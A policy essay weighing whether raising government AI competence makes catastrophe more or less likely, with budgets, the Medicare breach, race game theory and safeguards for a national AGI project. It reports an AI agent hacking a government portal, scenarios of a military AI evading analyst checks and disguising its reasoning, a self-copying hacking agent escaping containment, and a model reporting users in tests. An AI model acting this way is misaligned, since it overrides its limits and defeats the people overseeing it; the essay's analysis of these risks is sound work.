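# When raising government AI competence could make catastrophic outcomes more likely

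## What government AI competence means and how much of it exists

Governments and private donors are spending money to make states better at artificial intelligence. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the public body that tests advanced AI models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Anyone who approves such funding has to judge how it affects the chance of a catastrophe, and it is unclear even whether that chance rises or falls. Officials who understand AI better may see a danger early and stop it, but they may also help to build weapons, watch citizens more closely or hurry their country into a contest with a rival.

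Government AI competence, or state AI capacity, means a state's ability to understand, test, run and direct advanced AI. A catastrophic outcome means mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or a lasting seizure of power by a small group. Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, which means that the same skill, tool or facility can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a team that can tell whether an AI model would help someone break into a power grid has learned a good deal about how to do it. Diversion is the use of a capacity for a purpose other than the one it was funded for. Dual use makes diversion easy because nobody has to retrain the staff or replace the equipment.

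### Four components

Competence has four components. Expertise means having people who know how AI models work and how they fail. Compute is the chips and data centres that train or run the models. Access is the chance to examine models, often before release, and especially frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Adoption is a government's use of AI in its own work, as distinct from its ability to judge or regulate AI. Any of these can grow while the others stay the same or shrink.

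AI expertise in the US government has recently fallen while adoption has risen. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, counted 184 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2021 and 318 in 2024, during a Biden administration hiring drive. The second Trump administration then cut the federal workforce. From the start of 2025 to the study's publication in April 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that required AI expertise. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before.

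Governments can gain computing power without gaining technical staff. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, promised Britain computing power worth $50 million a year for five years, as Meese reported in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia* (2026). The gift is meant for testing the safety of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and for research on safeguards, and does not cover hiring. Congress has also treated computing and staffing separately. In June 2026 a House committee voted 29 to 0 to write the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing for academics, into law. At the same meeting, the committee did not settle how many technical experts the government's own AI testing centre may hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

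Access is the most fragile of the four because it depends on people outside the government that wants it. The AI Security Institute lists access to unreleased models among its resources, alongside its budget and staff. In autumn 2026 that access came into doubt and the obstacle then went away, both for reasons unrelated to the institute's skill or equipment. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two American companies would not submit their new models to the institute. In October, the Trump administration dropped its request that developers not share new models with the British before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph newspaper.

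Adoption, as Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought describes it, ranges from an official drafting letters with a chatbot to the automation of whole institutional processes. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) gives the example of an export-control agency whose systems would automatically monitor for violations. An agency can adopt AI extensively without learning to evaluate the systems it has bought.

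### Authority and willingness

A competent government may still lack the legal power to act. In American car safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has both competence and legal power. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. AI testing in the United States lacks that legal power, and companies shared details of their models voluntarily under President Biden, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The executive order of June 2026 gives agencies an early look at some models but keeps participation voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

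Britain is a clearer case because its government has more AI competence. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He based this warning on conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his response: a cabinet committee on AI, a push for an agreement among the G20 countries, and a request that the companies be transparent and work with AISI. The same announcement describes a bill that will oblige essential services to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that cut corners, but it proposes no such obligations for developers of frontier models.

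Willingness is a separate matter. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in government-backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). That is 500 times what it gives its testing centre in a year, so a general shortage of money does not explain the centre's size. Federal agencies must also document how they manage the risks of their "high-impact" AI systems, but Brookings found some of the required information missing for more than 85% of those in use. Vaintrob, who wants the government to adopt AI faster, concedes that poor judgement by leaders, polarisation and short-sighted incentives will also affect how well it responds to a crisis.

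Competence can sometimes make a government more willing to act. AISI's briefing came before Burnham's announcement and evidently influenced it. But he was also talking to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the same days, and his government was dealing with a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, so it is hard to say how much difference the briefing made on its own.

### How more competence could raise or lower the risk

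More competence could raise the chance of a catastrophic outcome by four routes.

- Surveillance and seizure of power. AI can sort through messages and camera footage on a scale that no police force could staff, and it can replace officials who might refuse an order. Leaders who want to stay in power then need the cooperation of fewer people.
- Weapons. Staff who learn to defend against engineered germs or AI-driven hacking learn much of what an attacker needs, and their government may ask them to use it.
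- Racing. A race is a competition in which each side can gain speed by giving up safety. Other countries may read one government's build-up as a threat and answer with a hastier one of their own.
- Capture. Regulatory capture is the steering of a public body towards the interests of those it oversees. Political capture is the steering of a technical body's findings by the leaders it reports to. A captured body can do more harm than an absent one if people trust its assurances.

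Government AI competence could also make catastrophe less likely, through foresight, enforcement and crisis response. Foresight means seeing a danger while there is time to prepare, as when AISI warned the prime minister about self-improving AI. Enforcement means checking whether developers follow the rules, which a regulator cannot do if it has to trust the developer's account of every test result. Crisis response means limiting the damage after something goes wrong, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws in public computer systems before more attackers use them.

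A single purchase can open several of these routes. A cluster of chips that lets a regulator rerun a company's safety tests can also run a surveillance system, and the budget would list it the same way for either use.

### The stock at the end of 2026

The American testing centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is AISI.

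| | CAISSI (United States) | AISI (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | £66 million, about $89 million |
| Proposed or promised | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032, in a House bill | A further £120 million, about $161 million |
| People | No permanent director | More than 100 technical staff |
| Sources | ABC News, Roll Call | AI Security Institute, HM Treasury |

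The Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. It is nearer a ninth at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The gap will probably widen. The Treasury announced the £120 million as a single sum, but if AISI spent it over three years, the yearly addition alone would be about five times CAISSI's entire current budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. CAISSI has also lost staff, stopped publishing its research and begun to report informally to the White House.

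The European Union and China are harder to place on this scale because neither has a budget directly comparable to the British or American one. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces a law as well as assessing models, and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutes. The AI Security Institute (AISI) claims in a job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, to be "the world's largest and best-funded team" working on advanced AI risks. If so, the European and Chinese teams are smaller, but an employer has an incentive to make strong claims when recruiting.

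Budgets leave out much of the compute. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of it, in public machines that it shares with universities and companies. The first stage of that programme paid for two supercomputers, in Cambridge and Bristol, at £250 million, and the government has since pledged more than £1 billion to make the programme twenty times larger by 2030 (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Industry supplies a growing part of the rest. Nvidia's contribution of $50 million a year equals more than half of AISI's regular budget. A new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats gets £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in free use of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, presumably valued at the companies' own prices. These donations add to the government's capacity, but the donors can decline to renew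 them, and two of the donors make the models that AISI tests.

All of these figures measure inputs. The outputs are less impressive, even at the better-funded of the two institutes. In de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). More money for testing improves understanding of the danger but does not necessarily show anyone how to remove it.

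AI use in the US government is widespread but mostly at an early stage. Five large agencies account for over half of the 3,600 uses that Brookings counted, and nearly 60% of the uses with a known status are still pilots or earlier. The count is rough because agencies report their own uses, some of the growth comes from clearer reporting instructions, and secret work is left out. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security together listed 256 law enforcement uses, about 7% of the total.

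Outside contractors do much of the work of building government AI systems. Among the systems whose origin agencies disclosed, contractors helped build 72% of those in full use, while projects still in development were split about evenly between contractors and agency staff. Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may be getting better at building their own tools, so more of the newer projects are in-house, or they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to make systems that work at scale. If the second explanation is right, a government could raise its adoption figures substantially and still depend on its suppliers. Hiring data fit that explanation better, since fewer than 3% of the 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI.

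Most of the US government's AI buying is military. Vaintrob put the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts at 70% to 90%, although the department has historically made up a minority of federal spending on information technology. The estimate dates from April 2025 and covers contracts, not salaries or the government's own machines, so the share of all federal AI spending may well be different now. Even a much lower share would matter to a funder, because money that raises the AI capacity of "the government" in general, without naming an office and a task, will go largely to existing programmes, the biggest of which are military.

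## The case for a more competent government

Vaintrob, who made that estimate of the military's share, still wants the American government to adopt AI faster. She argues that a government without AI skills would not slow the technology down. Companies would keep developing it, and officials would understand less and less of what the companies were doing.

### Three reasons to start early

Vaintrob first argues that AI may cause emergencies too complex and too fast for a government of ordinary competence to handle. Officials would have to work out what was happening and choose a response while also handling more administrative work. If regulators lacked good tools for checking compliance, AI companies would in effect regulate themselves, and she thinks one of them would then be more likely to release a model nobody can control. Agencies cannot acquire these abilities during an emergency because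 buying systems, vetting and training staff, and updating sensitive databases takes time.

She also worries that democratic institutions could lose relevance. Groups that use AI well may earn enormous profits and turn them into political influence, for instance through AI-assisted lobbying. Suppliers could take advantage of a government that cannot judge their products or do without them. Power could also shift inside the government, since an office that gets more done with AI will tend to take on more responsibility, even if nobody planned it. If that is right, democratic oversight depends on Congress and the courts keeping pace with the executive. Yet the bodies where Vaintrob would speed up adoption, such as the National Security Council, the Treasury and the State Department, include no court or part of Congress, although elsewhere in the piece she imagines AI tools for legislators.

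Her third reason turns the usual argument for caution around. It runs as follows:

1. Pressure to automate government work will keep growing, so the government will probably adopt advanced AI sooner or later.
2. If agencies start early, they can build up expertise, develop their own tools, test each system before relying on it, and use the time they save to manage the next one.
3. If they hold back, adoption will probably come in a rush, after a conspicuous failure or a change in political priorities. Agencies in a hurry will cut corners on security and testing.
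4. By then the best models will be more capable and will act more independently, so careless use of them will be more dangerous.
5. Fewer companies will probably make those models. The government will have less bargaining power, and the wider gap in skill will make its suppliers harder to oversee.

Slow adoption today therefore leads to more dangerous adoption later. This argument depends mostly on its second and third steps, and neither is certain. An agency learns little from AI that contractors build and run for it. Vaintrob concedes that steady adoption could make officials less alert to the risks, or make them want more automation than they can safely handle. A slow government may also never hurry, a possibility she plans for separately. Waiting also has an advantage that her argument leaves out, since banks and hospitals may find the worst faults in a product before a slow agency buys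 it. Her argument is strongest for work with no private equivalent, such as enforcing export controls or watching for missile launches, because waiting doesn't bring that advantage there. It supports starting careful trials now better than it supports a rapid expansion.

### What the American government lacks

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, focuses more on managing risks than on adoption. They say the government has the duty to protect national security, but most of the people who understand AI work for private companies. They want the government to build three capacities.

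The first is situational awareness, the ability to detect new AI capabilities and understand what they mean for security. Its main benefit is extra time to strengthen defences against disease or hacking. Cheaper and foreign models can usually do what a frontier model does soon afterwards, so a government that tests frontier models learns what many more people will shortly be able to do. Without such tests, even specialists can badly misjudge how fast AI is improving. Most of the virologists in one survey expected no AI model to beat a top virology team at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but by 2025 an OpenAI model had outscored 94% of experts and matched the best of them.

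The American government depends on companies' goodwill for this information, and Egan and colleagues think the goodwill may run out. Companies that are open can end up worse off than those that stay silent. When Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to the police or journalists during tests, the company drew criticism. Later tests found similar behaviour in competitors' models, whose makers had kept quiet. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose the company to liability or regulation.

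The second capacity, policy agility, is the ability to change the rules quickly when a risk appears. Egan and colleagues want a standing group on AI and national security, led jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. It would report regularly to Congress, and agencies would prepare plans for particular scenarios. The third capacity, incident response, means containing the damage from an AI failure or attack. A serious incident could hit power supplies, banks and the military at once, which is more than any existing agency covers. The proposals include regular exercises with AI companies, a formal review after each incident, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, on emergency practice.

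Egan and colleagues would give CAISI, as the American testing centre was then known, $59.2 million a year, roughly three to six times the $10 million to $20 million that, by their count, it received in fiscal 2025. They also want officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, to use if voluntary cooperation fails. Part of their case, aimed at people who dislike regulation, is that a prepared government protects the industry as well as the public. The United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and they fear that one bad AI incident could provoke a similar reaction.

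### Experts on call

A bigger budget for the testing centre would pay mainly for permanent staff and computing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has republished, covers the extra people a government would need in a crisis and how to bring them in within days or weeks.

The report gives four reasons for not keeping all these specialists on the payroll. Hiring hundreds of them at industry salaries would cost too much, and federal pay ceilings probably make it impossible. The people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government, close to the newest models. Officials cannot know in advance which skills a crisis will require. Permanent hiring is also slow and rigid, whereas a government that has prepared can call people up quickly.

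The government cannot currently bring in outside AI experts quickly. Even the faster hiring routes take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. One scheme for borrowing staff excludes for-profit companies, which employ many of the relevant experts. Many of those experts also own shares in AI companies and would be reluctant to sell them for a few weeks of public service. The most ambitious remedy is a national AI reserve corps, whose members the government would vet and train together in advance. During a call-up, it would pay them and protect their regular jobs, much as it does for military reservists. The government could also keep outside experts on retainer.

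LawAI's version sets out seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. Five of them start outside the government. In one, hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and post it online. In another, a hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in the AI system that protects the power grid, and the operators cannot simply turn the system off. The other two start with the government's own AI:

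- A military system that watches for strategic threats begins to issue alerts based on unreliable data. It evades the rule that two analysts must confirm each alert, and it disguises its reasoning when questioned.
- An intelligence agency builds a hacking agent and lets it copy itself, so that nobody can trace its operations back to the United States. The agent breaks out of a test, spreads through classified networks and reaches the open internet.

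A government with less AI competence could not have caused either of these. The reserve corps would be useful in all seven cases, but in these two it would be responding to harm caused by another part of the same government.

### Readiness to win a race

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, describes many of the same shortages from a different political position in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The institute notes that federal pay is capped at about $250,000, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000, and that the testing centre has only 20 to 30 full-time employees. It proposes raising the centre's budget to between $50 million and $100 million a year, a range that includes the CNAS figure. Like the reserve corps proposal, its plan includes a reserve of technical experts, who could serve up to 130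 days a year without giving up their private jobs.

The purpose is to win a race with China and other rivals. The testing centre would serve as a "front door" where companies could ask the government for help, including with deregulation. Its forecasters would look for future bottlenecks so officials could remove rules before those rules slowed the industry. Its work on technical standards would help fight foreign regulations such as the European Union's AI Act. The institute also wants data centres with at least 100,000 top-end chips, cleared for classified work, perhaps within 18 months. For comparison, the US military command for the Middle East bought 28 such chips in 2025, and its chief data officer called that a huge addition to its classified computing.

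Parts of the America First Policy Institute's proposals would alarm Vaintrob. She warns that American adoption could set off a reckless race to automate, and she advises against concentrating on military uses, while the institute wants adoption to make federal agencies more "lethal". The institute also suggests voluntary, confidential reports from companies, whereas Egan and colleagues want a plan for compulsory disclosure kept in reserve.

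The institute does agree with the others that the testing centre should check models for chemical, biological and cyber dangers, and that it should have more money. But a few dozen engineers cannot do everything on these lists. They could spend a year looking for dangerous capabilities or helping companies get rules repealed. Congress and the administration decide which, when they write the centre's mandate and choose its director. A donor who pays for a campaign to increase the budget has little influence over either decision.

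### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not find out until September. OpenAI owned the agent and was using it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

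The delay had three parts.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody; OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August at the latest |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from 11 September, staff at Services Australia |

More expertise in frontier AI would probably have made little difference to any of these. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute, which was among the last to hear. Pre-release testing would probably not have caught this agent either, because it was an internal system and the breach happened while OpenAI was still training it.

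Ordinary cybersecurity could have done far more. A more secure portal might have kept the agent out, and better monitoring might have caught it the same morning, 83 days before OpenAI wrote. The government had already told its agencies, in an advisory under the Protective Security Policy Framework (Australia's security rules for public bodies), that the basics of cybersecurity were its most effective defence. The advisory added that agencies did not need the most advanced AI models to stay protected, as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. After the breach, ministers ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

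The last nine days were an administrative failure. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed its email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia then took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it four days later. A named contact for AI companies and a rule about whom to alert would have cost very little.

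If the law had required OpenAI to notify the government within three days of recording the breach, Australia would have known by mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The duty would have to fall on the developer. A rule like Britain's planned 24-hour reporting requirement, which applies to essential services, would not have helped because Services Australia did not know it had been attacked.

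For this breach, then, better security would have done more than a reporting duty. But the duty would cover every system an agent might attack, including those whose owners never improve their security. It would also become more valuable as agents become more skilled, since the developer's records may be the only evidence of an intrusion that the victim cannot detect. However, companies can report only what they find, and having to report it gives them a reason to search less carefully. OpenAI found this breach by reviewing billions of past runs. A reporting law would therefore need to require such searches as well, and regulators would need enough technical skill to tell whether a company had done them properly.

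Australia has not yet created such a duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident, but the one on reporting is that it "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presented reporting as settled. The review also calls for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could give developers a reason to watch their agents more closely. The government plans a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

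## The case that a more competent government raises the danger

In two of the seven crises that LawAI describes, the government's own AI causes the harm. A sceptic about state AI capacity would expect more cases like those, and would doubt that anyone can fund the reserve corps without also helping the agency that builds the hacking agent. The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. AI skill and computing power are general-purpose. Whatever a government acquires for protection, it can also use to do harm.
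2. Within a state, both flow to the bodies with the most money and secrecy, usually the armed forces and the intelligence services.
3. Rival states respond to what they see, or to what they fear is going on out of sight.
4. A government rarely gives the capacity up again.

If all four claims are true, a grant for government AI expertise partly funds weapons and surveillance, and it may start or speed up a race.

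### How well the premises hold up

AI capacity is largely general-purpose. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that outsiders can hardly tell the military uses of general-purpose AI from the civilian ones. They therefore expect arms control for AI in general to fail, since inspectors could not verify compliance without also learning a country's military secrets. They make an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which other countries could easily spot, and nothing in the ordinary economy would depend on it yet. The exception may not last if developers learn to train such systems across many smaller sites. Even if it does, outsiders still could not tell whether a government's mid-sized cluster was testing models or choosing military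 targets.

There is less evidence that AI capacity moves from civilian offices to secretive agencies. Vaintrob's estimate that the military has a large share of federal AI contracts shows where the government initially spends its money, but not whether the military later takes over staff or machines that others paid for.

Governments have good reason to fear a rival's AI programme when they can't measure its abilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments looking at the same programme may therefore disagree about who is ahead. Yet they also judged in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, despite two years of American talk about winning. Private companies build the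 leading American models, so Chinese planners have plenty to worry about whether or not the US government hires more testers. A large state AI project would alarm them far more than a bigger testing centre.

Military capacity seems hard to take back, and the Pentagon is adding to it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command, as Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

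*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a one-page memo of 30 November that set the timetable for the new command. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December. The Pentagon is to discuss new powers with Congress by the end of the month, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the two officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can "delegate available authorities as necessary". The command would then be harder to close later, because it would have a commander, a staff in every service and people whose careers depended on it.

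Civilian capacity is much easier to remove, as the recent loss of staff across the federal government and at its AI testing centre shows. A donor who builds up government AI in general should therefore expect the protective part to disappear first, which strengthens the sceptic's case. But the new command grew out of the military's own drone programmes and needed nothing from a civilian testing centre. Denying the centre resources would not have stopped the command, and this weakens the sceptic's case.

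### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The most dangerous form of government competence may be a national project to build the strongest AI. The best-known American proposal for one appears in the *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. AGI means AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

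A year later the Trump administration applied the comparison to a goal other than building AGI. In November 2025 the president signed an order creating the Genesis Mission and describing it as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reported. The mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within ten years, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. At the end of 2026 private companies still train the strongest American models. In *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, Zhang objects that Washington is only a customer, buying services it neither controls nor understands.

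If Zhang is right, the government's lack of skill has been keeping it from a race of its own. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives some support to that idea. It describes a three-hour online forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy. Participants assumed that an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. Participants first made estimates alone, then read one another's reasons, looked at data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed their disagreements and estimated again.

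| Who builds the system | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Any government-led project | 34% |
| A consortium of laboratories under government leadership | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises midway | 4% |
| A company under legal compulsion | 3% |

The policy specialists put the chance of a government-led project at 40%, and the forecasters put it at 28%. If one succeeded, the group gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or an intelligence agency would control it, which implies a roughly 16% chance overall of a military or intelligence project. The group thought control by a civilian agency was slightly more likely, but the obvious candidate is the Department of Energy, which also looks after America's nuclear weapons.

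These figures are very uncertain. The average 90% range for a government-led project ran from 11% to 61%, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The historical evidence is also mixed. Governments led 78% of the megaprojects in the data, but government-led projects produced only 23% of past AI breakthroughs, so the estimate depends on whether advanced AI will be more like a megaproject or more like those breakthroughs.

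The participants' reasons may be more useful than their numbers. They thought fear of China might push the government to start an AI project, while tight budgets, a preference for free markets and a lack of in-house expertise might lead it to leave the work to companies. More competence would provide the expertise but not the money or the political will, so a government that already had both could start sooner.

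### Why winning might not help

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating under the very assumptions that motivate it: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would have to improve in a sudden leap, because rivals could match or interfere with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence by leaving a nuclear power unable to strike back.

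A country that expected to lose its deterrent might bomb or hack American data centres before the project finished, gambling that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons this might not happen and reject them all. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, so America would have no reason to hurry. America might keep its project secret, but large data centres are hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

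If the project survived that danger, its makers would still have to control the AI. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own country if it escaped control, and a sudden leap in ability would leave little time to develop better controls. Even a controllable AI would give a few officials or executives the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, including the means for a coup. If the project were hurried and secret, Congress and the public would have little chance to prevent one.

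The prediction of war is the least certain part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over its AI programme, because an attack might not work and officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

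Officials who dismiss superintelligence won't go to war over it, but they will also underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Good advisers would make them take that risk seriously, but could also give them a reason to go to war. Burnham's warning about self-improving AI suggests that at least one government no longer dismisses superintelligence, and so far he has responded by seeking an international agreement. A government with more weapons and a closer rival might respond differently to the same briefing.

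A race would also waste much of the competence that Egan and colleagues want to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a test for dangerous abilities is useful only if someone can halt development when the results are bad. A country determined to finish first is unlikely to do that, even if its testing centre describes the danger accurately. Speed also hurts research directly, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

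Military AI could make nuclear war more likely well before superintelligence exists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that autonomous weapons could knock out the systems that command nuclear forces, that AI-assisted intelligence could locate missile submarines, and that automated advice could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Even a false belief that the other side has these abilities could make a nuclear power quicker to fire. The Autonomous Warfare Command is relevant to the danger from autonomous weapons because its purpose is to field unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

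### If the rival races anyway

These arguments are inconclusive if China will race whatever America does. The world would then face most of the dangers even if America held back, and America would also risk losing the race.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reply succeeds. American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider equally bad. Leaders who care only about national survival will go ahead. But if an agreement with inspections lowered the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same leaders would hold back.

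Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyze the choice in four stages, each changing one part of the racers' view of it. They use numbers to rank the outcomes for one country, where higher is better, and warn against reading much into the exact values.

| Stage | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It alone holds back | Chance of the rival's restraint needed to make holding back the better choice |
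|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' own view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | None is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| The winner's advantage is less certain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | None is enough; certainty gives a tie |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1/3 |

The last column is calculated from the other numbers. In the final row, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than one third.

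The danger of a race is therefore not enough to make restraint sensible. In the first two rows, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about the prize only bring restraint to a tie with racing. But when cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, but they put a much higher value on avoiding a race. Their payoffs (10, 2, 1 and 0 in the order of the table) lower the threshold for holding back to a one-in-nine chance that the other country will do the same.

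Much therefore depends on whether cooperation is realistic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect gains from shared safety research, common rules and inspections, but they do not estimate how likely China and the United States are to agree on any of them. They also decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, a certainty they consider unrealistic. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models openly. A country that started racing because it feared its rival would race could convince the rival to do so.

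That is a good answer to people who call a race inevitable, but a cautious leader may race without being certain that the rival will. On the numbers in the final row, a two-thirds chance is enough. The leader's decision depends on how well the government can judge the rival's intentions and check its promises. Katzke and Futerman think that satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could do most of the checking, and that imperfect checks would be enough because both sides have so much to lose. Governments would need capable technical staff to run these checks, so the case against a national AI project also depends on government competence, though at inspecting data centres rather than building superintelligence.

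### Safeguards for a national project

A government that went ahead could still make its project less dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the United States should have one. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and proposes seven safeguards:

- Technical staff report dangers at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. They also have protected ways to dissent.
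- Both staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause, and the project must make a positive case for safety before each new stage.
- A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, can refuse permission to train a new model or give a system more access.
- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitical unit follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises, including the theft of the model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
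- Researchers develop ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board limits how far AI systems may take over the research.

The reporting system has an encouraging precedent. In 1959 the American government set up a channel for urgent intelligence warnings, and within a year the time these took to reach the White House had fallen from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adapting this channel for warnings about dangerous models.

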